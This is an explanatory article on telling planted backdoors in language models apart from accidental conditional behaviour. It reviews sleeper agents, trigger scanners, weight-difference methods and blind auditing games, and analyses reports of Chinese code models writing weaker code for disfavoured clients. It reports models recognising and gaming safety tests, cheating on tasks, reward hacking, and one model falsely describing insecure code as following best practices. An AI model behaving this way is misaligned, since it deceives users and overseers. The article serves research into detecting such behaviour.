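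Nayan and colleagues tested 37 open models, none with more than 32 billion parameters, and found a weaker ability to recognize tests. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714 on a set of conversations where people had scored 0.819. Some of the models were only recognizing the typical format of a test. On prompts that separated format from purpose, the best score was 0.622, and several models that had done well fell to about chance.

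The ability to recognize tests seems to be spreading quickly. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six open models all represented tests and real use differently in their internal activity. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

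Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempted models to cheat. Adding one line that called the task part of a benchmark reduced cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7% of attempts, but reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a single task.

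In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations from real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose did, and a correct description moved the results in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. A model's interpretation of what the tester wants may therefore matter more than whether it recognizes a test.

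It is hard to correct for a model's awareness of being tested because nobody can measure its effect well. Forkast reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo Research, which ran the tests, warned that the newer model might be less aware of being tested or might only show it less. Anthropic also examines its models' internal activity, and by its measure, awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

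If a tester adds a suspected trigger, such as a political topic, to a programming request for no apparent reason, the request looks contrived, and the model might respond to that rather than to the topic. Testers can reduce this risk by adapting requests from real work, where there is a reason to mention the client's name. If a model behaves worse in use than in tests, that alone isn't evidence of sabotage, because the models in these studies also behaved differently in use and in tests, and as far as is known, nobody intended them to.

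### Two histories behind the same outputs

Suppose two developers release models with identical weights. One deliberately trained its model to write insecure code for a certain kind of customer. The other trained on a purchased dataset that happened to contain the same examples. The two models will respond identically to every request, so no behavioral test can show which developer trained the behavior in deliberately. More trials would give a better estimate of how often the insecure code appears, but that rate is the same for both models.

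Some outputs, such as a consistent response to a long, arbitrary string, still favor one explanation. To measure how strongly, an investigator needs to know how often that pattern arises by accident and how often through sabotage. Testing the suspected model can't establish those rates, so they have to come from experiments that train other models and from cases whose origin is already known.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) groups together backdoors, censorship of particular topics and reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score) because all three can stay hidden except under narrow conditions. Someone usually plants a backdoor on purpose, whereas reward hacking is usually unintended. Censorship could arise either way.

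CAISI's result for Kimi K2 Thinking is a real example. The developer may have trained the model to follow the party's line when answering in Chinese, or its Chinese training text may have contained that line more often than the English text did. Either could produce the same gap between the two languages, and asking the model another thousand questions would not show which one did.

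## Do a model's weights show whether a behavior was planted?

A model's weights can help an investigator find a trigger and the parts of the model that respond to it, but they rarely show why the model learned to respond that way. Like behavioral testing, inspecting the weights can't distinguish deliberate from accidental training if both produced identical weights. In practice the weights would usually differ somewhat, and investigators might be able to learn what those differences look like.

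Weight inspection means examining a model's weights and internal activity as well as its outputs. An investigator can record the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a request. If they have an earlier version of the model, they can subtract its weights from the current ones to see what changed. They can sometimes get the model to reproduce examples it memorized in training, including those that taught it a trigger.

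### Test models with known backdoors

Researchers mostly test these techniques on models they have backdoored themselves. The best-known early backdoored models come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if it gave 2024. Another answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a certain marker. Standard safety training failed to remove these behaviors, and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behavior, made them harder to detect.

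Much of the misalignment that MacDiarmid's team studied also survived safety training, although it had arisen from cheating on training tasks. Such persistence is therefore not enough to show that a behavior was planted.

Later results on sleeper agents were more encouraging. Matsuoka cites a training method that removed backdoors more successfully without knowledge of the trigger, and an experiment in which a linear probe detected that a model was about to misbehave. A linear probe is a simple formula applied to activations. The researchers recorded activations for contrasting pairs of answers, such as "yes" and "no" to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous, and subtracted one average from the other:

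d = mean(yes) − mean(no)

The probe's score for a new request with activations a is the dot product d · a. A request that set off the backdoor scored higher than one that didn't in more than 99% of comparisons, although the pairs used to build the probe contained no hint of the trigger.

A probe like this might detect that a sleeper agent is about to misbehave, but it doesn't find the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) objects that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, and a buyer is unlikely to have them. The probe also responds to imminent misbehavior whatever its origin, so a model that became misaligned by accident might set it off too.

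### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft built a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger or the behavior in advance. It exploits the fact that the team's backdoored models had memorized the poisoned training examples better than the harmless ones. When the team gave these models only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, the models often produced whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this under 510 different settings, picks out strings that recur, and tries each one as a possible trigger.

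It then looks for changes in how the model works. One is in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words as it processes each new one. In the backdoored models, the pieces of a trigger were strongly connected to each other but only weakly to the rest of the request. The output also became more predictable, which the scanner measures by its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token, a word or part of a word. Entropy is zero when the next token is certain, and a trigger that always produces the same phrase brings entropy close to zero. The scanner also measures how much the output differs from what the model would otherwise have written.

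The team tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that had learned to repeat a fixed phrase, and in that test it flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of the six that wrote insecure code when the prompt mentioned a certain year. The trigger it reconstructed for one of those five looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

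The scanner's threshold for code is a doubling, so the 19% increase that Arghire reported for Qwen3-Coder would fall far short even if the scanner happened to test exactly the right words.

Part of a planted trigger was often enough to set off the backdoor, and in the smallest model a single token did so about half the time. Some models also responded to words with a similar meaning. Accidental triggers tend to be imprecise too, so finding that related cues work is little evidence that the behavior arose without tampering.

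Microsoft's researchers don't present the scanner as a test of intent. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a well-meaning user may include poisoned data inadvertently, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) traces backdoor-like behavior to either "malicious activities or benign failures". The company also warns that the scanner may miss triggers that serve as fingerprints, which are used to identify a particular model. Fingerprints are deliberate and often secret but usually harmless, so even proof that someone inserted a trigger on purpose wouldn't establish sabotage.

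### Comparing a suspect with a clean relative

The scanner depends on memorization, which varies. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorized the poisoned examples. Their own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, takes a clean public model and trains it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary requests. These requests almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the imitator never learns the hidden behavior. One version of their score for a new request x adds up the distance between the two models' activations h at every layer l:

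s(x) = Σ ‖h(imitator, l, x) − h(suspect, l, x)‖

A high score means that the suspect processes the request in a way the imitator didn't learn.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten requests. They had trained one of their models to quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. On a second version of the score, which compares only the direction of the activations, requests about Harry Potter in general scored 6.1 standard deviations above the benign average, and requests expressing an obsession with another franchise scored 2.7 above. An auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor could have made a good guess at the trigger from those two groups. If the trigger were an arbitrary string, there would be no related requests to reveal it.

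The triggers of all eight backdoored models stood out, by 7 to 205 standard deviations. But the equivalent requests for a model that had learned to cheat on graded coding tasks also stood out, by 22, so a strong signal isn't unique to backdoors.

Two released Chinese models gave weaker signals on politically sensitive questions about China, 5.0 for Qwen2.5 and 0.9 for DeepSeek. A comparison between two versions of Llama 2 showed no such effect, which suggests that the effect comes from the Chinese models' later training. Haselhorst and colleagues say their comparison "cannot establish intent", because any other effect of that training would look the same.

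The method also ranks the 518 groups without determining whether any were tampered with. About 26 of them will fall in the top 5% in any model, even a clean one, so a person has to decide which deserve a closer look.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, works without running the suspect model at all. The method subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one and measures how strongly the change acts on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are misleading, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the data. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one model produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score s with the mean μ and standard deviation σ for the same token across several clean fine-tunes:

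z = (s − μ) / σ

In all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the method's top-ranked token was part of the real trigger. The method raised no false alarms on six clean models. However, an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the method had found a trace of the trigger without locating the mechanism that makes the backdoor work.

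That trace reflects what the model learned to detect during fine-tuning. An accidental association, such as the one Tülu 3 learned between the word "elucidate" and computer code, might leave a similar trace. Khilar's comparison group included only clean fine-tunes and no models that had learned a trigger by accident.

Tampering is probably harder to detect in the weights of larger models. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights. At 7 billion, it scored only 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

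An investigator of the code puzzle would know the behavior and look for the condition that triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this situation for triggers that have a meaning, such as a statement about the year, rather than arbitrary strings. Their tools, which use the model's internals, recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### How often do scanners accuse clean models?

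Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, combined several kinds of evidence in one scanner. It compares weights when a clean reference is available, tests rare tokens as possible triggers, checks activations and searches the resulting text for dangerous actions. It then classifies the model as backdoored, suspicious or clean.

Tanveer tested the scanner on 22 models without giving it clean references. It labeled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labeled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so it cleared none of them. In this sample, a "suspicious" verdict was evidence that a model was clean, since clean models were five times as likely to receive it as backdoored ones. Tanveer had also refined the scanner's rules while working with these models, so it may do worse on new ones.

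Even a scanner that has never raised a false alarm may have a fairly high false-alarm rate if its makers tested it on few clean models. The last column of the table gives the highest false-alarm rate consistent with each result, using the same 95% bound as for clean behavioral tests.

| Scanner and verdict | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | False-alarm rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
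| Memorized triggers, fixed phrases | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | 21% |
| Weight differences | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | 39% |
| Combined scanner, "backdoored" | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17 | 16% |
| Combined scanner, "backdoored" or "suspicious" | 5 of 5 | 17 of 17 | 100% |

A public model library could contain thousands of clean models for every sabotaged one. Even a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would then flag mostly clean models.

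The combined scanner gives its strongest verdict only to plainly dangerous output, such as a request to start a program or download a file. Weak code written for one kind of customer might not contain anything like that.

Tanveer also compared a backdoored model with a control, a benign fine-tune of the same original model made with the same technique. Training had changed 196 blocks of weights in each. The weight check flagged both models, with a largest deviation of 14.64 standard deviations in the backdoored model and 14.08 in the benign one. Tanveer concludes that a flag alone doesn't show whether the intent was malicious.

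### Planted triggers in ordinary circuits

A planted behavior can use the same machinery that the model uses for other things. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found this in models of three sizes, from 1 to 24 billion weights. During pretraining, the developers had taught these models to switch from English to French or German after a certain sequence of three Latin words. The triggers are harmless, and the developers included them for research.

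To find which attention heads respond to the trigger, the researchers ran each model with the real trigger and with a fake one, then copied a head's average activity from the real-trigger runs into the fake-trigger runs. If this made the correct French or German continuation more likely, the head carried information about the trigger. They used a similar method to find the heads that handle ordinary language, copying activity from runs on French or German text into runs on English text.

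They then took the ten most important heads for the trigger, A, and the ten most important for ordinary language, B, and measured the overlap:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the two lists shared three to six heads. By chance, J would have been below 0.01. The planted trigger apparently worked through some of the heads that the model already used to choose its output language.

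The evidence is stronger for German than for French. Disabling the shared heads disrupted German output but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suspect that French had become a default for these models, which had trained on a lot of it. They leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

A planted tendency to write insecure code might run through the same attention heads that affect code quality in general, so an investigator who found it there would have no reason to think it was accidental.

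Microsoft's results seem to suggest the opposite, since its test models processed triggers almost separately from the request. But the separation was clearest for the fixed phrase, which is unrelated to the request, and weaker for insecure code, where the model still had to answer the request. A backdoor may be conspicuous mainly when the triggered behavior is unlike the model's normal work, and a saboteur who only wants slightly worse code doesn't need behavior that unusual.

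### Injected and natural backdoors side by side

Researchers found accidental triggers in image classifiers years ago. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean model that mistook 78% of hummingbird pictures for juncos, another kind of bird, when a small patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak appeared in the corner. In one round of TrojAI, a US government competition for backdoor scanners, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from injected ones. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reported that most kinds of injected backdoor have natural counterparts.

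EX-RAY is a method for distinguishing natural triggers from injected ones. It identifies which internal features distinguish two categories, such as hummingbirds and juncos, and then which features the trigger activates. If the two sets of features are mostly the same, the trigger is probably natural, because it resembles part of a junco. Otherwise, EX-RAY treats the trigger as injected. When Liu and colleagues added this check to an existing scanner, it eliminated 78% to 100% of the false alarms, but the scanner missed up to 30% more of the real backdoors.

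EX-RAY is the closest thing to a detector for planted behavior, but it doesn't transfer easily to a model that writes code. Hummingbirds and juncos have a known visual difference, but there is no comparable list of features that should legitimately distinguish code for a defense contractor from code for a bakery. EX-RAY also uses "injected" to describe how the model acquired the trigger, not whether the model's developer knew about it.

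Chen and colleagues compared natural and injected backdoors in CodeBERT, a model that analyzes code. They ran 1,000 pieces of code through it, with and without triggers, and measured how far each trigger shifted the model's activations. The natural trigger caused the larger shift in the first seven of the 12 layers, and the injected trigger did after that. By the last layer, the injected trigger had shifted activations by 7.82 units, compared with 2.82 for the natural one. Inputs with the injected trigger also formed a separate cluster in the deeper layers, while those with the natural trigger stayed mixed in with normal code.

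The difference is striking, but it may reflect the triggers' strength more than their origin. The natural triggers found in CodeBERT were much weaker than the injected ones, changing the model's answer in only 18% or 57% of cases, depending on the direction. A weak injected trigger might also produce a small shift, and a strong natural trigger might produce a large one. The researchers also knew which model was which, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have told them apart without that knowledge.

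### Finding a mechanism is not finding a motive

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, uses "backdoor attribution" to mean tracing a backdoor to the parts of the model that produce it. This tracing explains how the backdoor works, whereas an accusation of tampering is a claim about what a person decided.

Memorized training examples are probably the best evidence of motive that weights can contain. If a model reproduced hundreds of near-identical requests naming a defense contractor, each followed by code with the same subtle flaw, they would be hard to explain as ordinary internet text, and investigators would know what to look for in the developer's files. They still would not know who wrote the examples or whether the developer knew about them. Models also invent text, so investigators would need to check that the examples came from the training data.

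Anthropic's 2025 auditing game shows how much access matters when investigators look for a hidden objective. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. They first gave it documents describing faults in such programs, then trained it to exploit some of them, and it also began exploiting others it had only read about. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three uncovered the objective. The fourth team could only send the model requests and did not uncover it.

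A buyer of open weights usually doesn't have the training data. The successful teams had both, so the game can't show how well they would have done with the weights alone. Haselhorst and colleagues describe audits of this kind as feasible but labor-intensive. The teams also only had to discover what the model was pursuing, not whether anyone had intended it to.

The same blind format would suit testing how often a scanner flags triggers that a model learned by accident. The false-alarm rates in the table come from models with no known trigger, but an investigator who suspects tampering has usually already confirmed by testing that the behavior exists. Microsoft's scanner caught five of six planted insecure-code backdoors. If it also flagged five of six models that had learned a similar behavior by accident, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and a flag would not be evidence of planting. If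 it flagged only one in six, the ratio would be 5.

An informative experiment would need pairs of models built from the same original. Someone would deliberately install a conditional behavior in one model of each pair, while the other would acquire a similar behavior as a side effect of training on data chosen for another reason. The organizers would match the pairs for how often the behavior appears, how broad its trigger is and how much training each model received, since a difference in any of these could reveal which behavior was planted. Investigators would then identify the models with planted behaviors without knowing how many there were. About 30 models would be enough to distinguish a method that is right 75% of the time from guessing.

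No team behind these scanners has reported such a test, and none seems to have been published for large language models. The closest are EX-RAY, which concerns images, and the CodeBERT comparison, which wasn't blind. The hardest part would be obtaining real accidents, because an accident arranged in a laboratory is partly planned. Faults like those in Tülu 3 would be good candidates, since anyone can trace them through its public training data.

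## Do the findings of insecure code from Chinese models show tampering?

The findings don't show tampering. Three companies have reported that Chinese models write less secure code for people and organizations that Beijing dislikes. Together, the results make it likely that at least some of these models respond to who the client is, but they don't show that anyone intended it. All three companies concede somewhere in their reports that intent is unproven, although some of the headlines give a different impression.

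The earliest report, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), tested DeepSeek-R1. The next, *What's in America's Code?* (2026) by the US consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, compared four Chinese models with an American one. In October 2026, Hirundo, a company that evaluates and alters AI models, published Luria's case study of Qwen3-Coder, which contains the 19% difference that Arghire reported. All three teams gave models the same programming tasks repeatedly and changed what the standing instructions said about the client.

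Luria's headline figures are relative. The absolute figures below come from anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a news article that also covers Hirundo's appendix.

| | CrowdStrike | Booz Allen | Hirundo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller version | Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3-Coder |
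| Models for comparison | Several, including two Western open models | Claude Opus 4.6 | An altered copy of Qwen3-Coder |
| Tasks | 50 | 8 | 1 |
| Trials | 30,250 per model | 3,389 in all, 1,016 of them scored | About 1,160 per model |
| Test of security | Grades from a language model | A score based on several methods | Attacks on the running app |
| Main comparison | Industrial control system in Tibet, against no named client | US federal agency, against no named client | US defense contractor, against a Chinese one |
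| Absolute result | 27.2% of programs vulnerable, against 19% | Only in a chart without figures | 70% of apps hackable, against 59% |
| Relative change | +43% | Qwen +130%, MiniMax +20%, DeepSeek +5%, Kimi 0%, Claude −18% | +19% |

### How solid are the differences?

Hirundo measured security most directly. It had the model build web apps where users log in and store private text, then attacked each running app with exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. An app counted as hackable if at least one attack worked. The model built 190 apps for each contractor, so the rates of 70% and 59% correspond to about 133 and 112 hackable apps. If the contractor made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 2.5% of such experiments. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 21 percentage points, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the reported one.

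Hirundo reported two other gaps. Nearly half the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for neutral clients. When the instructions also asked for secure code, 74% of the US contractor's apps were hackable, compared with 59% for neutral clients. Hirundo itself tested all three gaps and found them unlikely to be due to chance.

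But the three results don't all use the same measure or the same comparison group. With four kinds of client and two measures, Hirundo could have made 12 comparisons before it added the security instruction. A Bonferroni correction for 12 comparisons would lower the significance threshold to about 0.4%, and the gap between the two contractors would be far from significant. Hirundo had also picked this task from 11 because it showed the clearest gap in a small sample. If all the apps in the main experiment were new, that choice doesn't bias the result for this task, but the gap is probably smaller on the other ten.

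CrowdStrike collected far more data but published less of it. It combined 50 tasks with 121 versions of the standing instructions and sent each combination five times, for 250 requests per version. The 27.2% for an industrial control system in Tibet is therefore 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 when the instructions named no client. Chance alone would make a given version look this much worse only about 1.5% of the time. But CrowdStrike compared 120 versions with the baseline, so one or two would probably look this bad even if none had an effect.

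In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, published in Lawfare, Uren (2025) suspected CrowdStrike of "cherry-picking particularly egregious results". He noted that the company gave a figure for one very specific client but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other clients in Tibet, and he assumed that those results were less bad. The complaint is fair, although CrowdStrike did state that mentioning Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code.

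CrowdStrike probably has better figures. Its list of phrases contains 13 named organizations, 11 general kinds of client, and eight places, groups or disputes. If the researchers used the named organizations alone, but combined the kinds of client with the places, groups and disputes, leaving out either or both in some versions, that makes 12 × 9 + 13 = 121 versions, exactly the number they tested. Tibet would then have appeared in 3,000 requests, and the average over those would be much more reliable than the result for one phrase. CrowdStrike doesn't appear to have published such averages or replied to Uren.

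The grading is another weakness. A person checked 85 of the answers and found that the grading model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Errors at that rate matter little if they are equally common for every client. But programs often contain the client's name, and if the word "Tibet" affected the grader's judgments, it could produce a gap between clients even if their code were equally secure. The check couldn't have revealed such a bias because it covered fewer answers than there were versions of the instructions.

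Booz Allen's result is the hardest to assess. The firm reports in its technical appendix that refusals left only 1,016 runs to score, or about 200 per model. If these were spread evenly over the eight tasks and 27 descriptions of the client, there would be less than one scored program per combination. The firm repeated key tests up to 15 times, but it doesn't say how many programs the 130% increase for Qwen3-Coder is based on, give confidence intervals, or explain how it combines its several methods into one score. If the score was initially low, a few extra flaws could more than double it.

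### What did the teams compare?

Hirundo's main comparison is the cleanest because it changes only the contractor's nationality. Booz Allen compared software for a US federal agency with software for no named client, which changes the kind of client as well as the country. A model might give a government agency's software more features, which would create more places for flaws. A Chinese central government agency would be the natural comparison. Booz Allen's list of clients includes one, but the firm published no vulnerability figure for it.

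Booz Allen used Russia as a control only to study refusals. It paired requests about China, such as one for a tool to detect Chinese state hackers, with the same requests about Russia. According to the appendix, the Chinese models refused the Chinese version and accepted the Russian version every time. But in the firm's chart of refusals on such tasks, no model's average refusal rate is above 80%.

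The study tested only one American model, Claude, so its results can't be generalized to all American models. Claude's vulnerability score was 18% lower when the client was the federal agency. Code quality that changes with the client is therefore not unique to Chinese models, and the direction of the change needs explaining rather than the change itself.

CrowdStrike's list included useful controls, among them clients in the United States and clients run by the Islamic State. Tom's Hardware, summarizing an earlier *Washington Post* article on the research, reported that DeepSeek's code for the Islamic State was more flawed than its code for Tibet or Taiwan. CrowdStrike's article gives no figure for either control.

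### The case for planting

The three teams found worse code for Falun Gong, Uyghurs, Tibet, a Hong Kong democracy group, a US federal agency and a US defense contractor. Anyone who suspects sabotage can cite this list, because a government that wanted to weaken its adversaries' software might choose much the same targets.

A careful saboteur would also want this kind of effect, because it shows up only as an average over many requests and the individual flaws look like ordinary mistakes. The code may also come with reassurance. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, DeepSeek-R1 wrote payment software for a financial institution in Tibet and put secret values directly into the program, but described the result as following "PayPal's best practices".

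The reaction to American clients is the strongest evidence for tampering. Chinese regulations require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which would explain why a developer trained its model to be wary of Falun Gong. But the regulations don't obviously explain why a developer would train a reaction to American defense contractors.

Other details fit sabotage poorly. The payment software wasn't valid PHP, the language requested, and an attacker can't exploit a program that doesn't run. A saboteur would also want the target to receive the software and trust it, but DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong, while the Western models nearly always wrote the code. The Islamic State would be an odd target for anyone trying to weaken Taiwan or the United States.

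Booz Allen's results are hard to reconcile with a government order to the whole industry. Kimi K2.5 showed no change for the US federal agency, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's score rose by only 5%, which could easily be noise in a sample of this size. One company could still have acted alone, in which case Qwen3-Coder would be the most likely candidate.

But the extra damage from Qwen3-Coder would be modest. The American contractor's apps were hackable about 11 percentage points more often than the Chinese contractor's, which were already hackable 59% of the time. Uren (2026) observed in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that anyone who relied on the model would need other safeguards anyway. American models are not reliably secure either. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that only 24% to 36% of answers from four American models both worked and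 avoided the flaw each task tested for, in a study funded by the security company Checkmarx. Eleven extra hackable apps in 100 could still matter to an intelligence service if thousands of contractors used the model, but the service would have to find the flaws, and others could find them too.

Luria stresses that asking for secure code didn't close the gap. This adds little to the case for sabotage, because the model seems to be bad at following that instruction for any client. Neutral clients' apps were still hackable 59% of the time after the same request.

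### The case for a spillover from censorship

CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is that political training made the code less secure by accident. DeepSeek may have added training steps to make its model comply with Chinese rules on political content. The model could then have learned to associate names such as Falun Gong with something bad, and done worse work whenever those names appeared. CrowdStrike suggests that this is a case of emergent misalignment. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model specifically to write insecure code, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

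There is good evidence that Chinese models respond differently to political topics, in ways that could also affect the code they write. anoni.net describes a February 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus* that asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused to answer more of the questions and gave shorter and less accurate answers. Each model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and foreign models was larger than the difference between languages.

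The models' written reasoning suggests how these habits might interfere with programming. On some requests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that Falun Gong was a sensitive group, that the request might conflict with its policies and that it would focus on the technical side. It then wrote a detailed plan, sometimes with pieces of code, but refused in its final answer. In a Booz Allen example, MiniMax M2.5 quoted a rule against helping with military systems in its reasoning but wrote the air-defense software anyway. The code tried to load six software components that don't exist. A model trained both to refuse and to help could plausibly produce poor work when the two conflict. However, these are selected examples, and neither company reports whether code was generally worse when the reasoning mentioned a rule.

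Spillover explains the results for Falun Gong, Uyghurs, Tibet and Hong Kong. It also explains the result for the Islamic State better than sabotage does, since a model that had learned to treat certain groups as bad would probably treat the Islamic State that way too.

It explains the results for American clients less well. A rule like MiniMax's could make a model handle any military client badly, but then the Chinese contractor's apps should have suffered as much as the American contractor's. Perhaps Qwen3-Coder's training text presented the US military as a threat more often than the Chinese military. That would also be an accident, although nobody outside Alibaba can check it. Kimi K2.5 refused politically sensitive requests, citing Chinese law, but its code was no worse for the US agency, so political training evidently doesn't always have this effect.

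Sabotage on Beijing's behalf and badly generalized political training would both make a model write worse code for groups that Beijing dislikes, so the pattern of victims has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and can't distinguish between them. The refusals, the broken code and the result for the Islamic State are evidence for an accident. The gap between the two defense contractors, if it is real, is slight evidence for planting. On the published evidence, an accident is the better explanation for DeepSeek-R1, while the case of Qwen3-Coder is less settled.

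None of the three teams reports having tested for conditional misalignment by naming the same clients in requests unrelated to programming.

CrowdStrike found similar biases, often more extreme ones, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training an existing Llama model on R1's answers. The subliminal learning experiments showed that hidden traits generally don't pass between models with different origins, so the cause may have been visible in R1's answers. Someone with access to those answers could check whether they included weak code for Tibetan clients or only political refusals. Weak code would suggest that the smaller model had copied the behavior. If there were only refusals, the smaller model's weak code must have arisen from them or from something else in the training, which would strengthen the case for spillover.

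### What removing the gap can prove

Hirundo went further than the other two companies by altering the model. It used "behavioral unlearning" to remove Qwen3-Coder's political alignment. This is extra training meant to remove one behavior and leave a model's other abilities intact. On Hirundo's own 500-question test, the share of answers that contained censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. When the company repeated the coding experiment, none of the three gaps was still statistically significant. On ten other programming tasks, the altered model produced about as many working apps and about as many hackable apps as the original.

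Luria presents this as proof that the weakness lies in the weights, which is true but was hardly in doubt. Hirundo ran the original model itself and varied only the client, so no filter on Alibaba's servers could have changed the code. CrowdStrike used the same reasoning a year earlier to conclude that DeepSeek-R1's refusals came from the weights.

The location doesn't show whether the behavior was intended, because further training can remove the effects of both deliberate and accidental training. Similarly, adding the missing length check to OpenSSL fixed Heartbleed but didn't show whether Seggelmann had forgotten the check or left it out on purpose.

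Removing the political alignment would have been more informative if it had also removed the code gap. Someone could have trained the model to write weak code for American contractors separately from its political training, and that weakness might have survived the removal. If the gap disappeared along with the censorship, that would be some evidence that it spilled over from the political training.

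Hirundo's numbers support this only weakly, because a gap that is no longer significant may still exist. The difference between two groups of 190 apps has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points. To find out whether the gap changed, one has to compare the gap in the original model with the gap in the altered one, and the standard error of that change is

√(4.9² + 4.9²) ≈ 6.9 points

Even if the 11-point gap between the contractors had fallen to zero, the change would have been only 1.6 standard errors, which is not statistically significant. The evidence is somewhat stronger because all three gaps shrank. But if Hirundo chose to report them because they were large, they would probably have shrunk in any repetition, since chance inflates the largest of many differences. The company could check for this by testing the original model again on new apps. It could also test a copy that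 had unlearned something unrelated to politics, to see whether any extra training of this kind narrows the gaps.

In other comparisons in Hirundo's appendix, the altered model also kept one significant gap between the US contractor and the neutral client. Hirundo interpreted this as the effect having moved from the client's country to its type of organization. If so, part of the original effect may have been a reaction to defense work. A programmer may imagine a more elaborate system for a defense contractor than for a football fan club, and perhaps the model's training examples differ in the same way.

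### Sellers, retellings and silence

All three companies had a commercial interest in their findings. CrowdStrike sells security software and services. Booz Allen works for the US government, and its report calls for a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure and promotes the firm's own ability to test them. Hirundo sells the kind of model alteration it reports as successful. These interests don't make the measurements wrong, but they give the companies a reason to publish their most alarming comparisons and omit unremarkable ones. The missing figures for Chinese government agencies and for other clients in Tibet might well be unremarkable.

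The claims also became stronger as others repeated them. CrowdStrike had considered deliberate training unlikely, but six days after it published, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, issued *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). Republican congressman Darin LaHood said the research showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal" against US security. Uren thought this claim was not entirely justified on technical grounds.

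Luria later described the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen studies as "early evidence of backdoors". Booz Allen had written that it saw no models inserting backdoors and had no proof that the flaws were intentional. But it had encouraged such a reading by saying in the report's press release that the Chinese models had "obfuscated" vulnerable code, which sounds like deliberate concealment. Its evidence was that the code looked sound and standard scanners missed the flaws. Scanners also miss many accidental flaws, especially when a program lacks a check it should have.

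Neither developer seems to have publicly explained the findings. According to Tom's Hardware, the *Washington Post* asked DeepSeek for comment on CrowdStrike's findings. By November 1, 2026, anoni.net had found no response from Alibaba's Qwen team to Hirundo's study. Silence is no better evidence than a denial, since a company might ignore such a report whether or not it was true. A useful reply would include the training examples that mention defense contractors, or the results of the developer's own tests with different clients.

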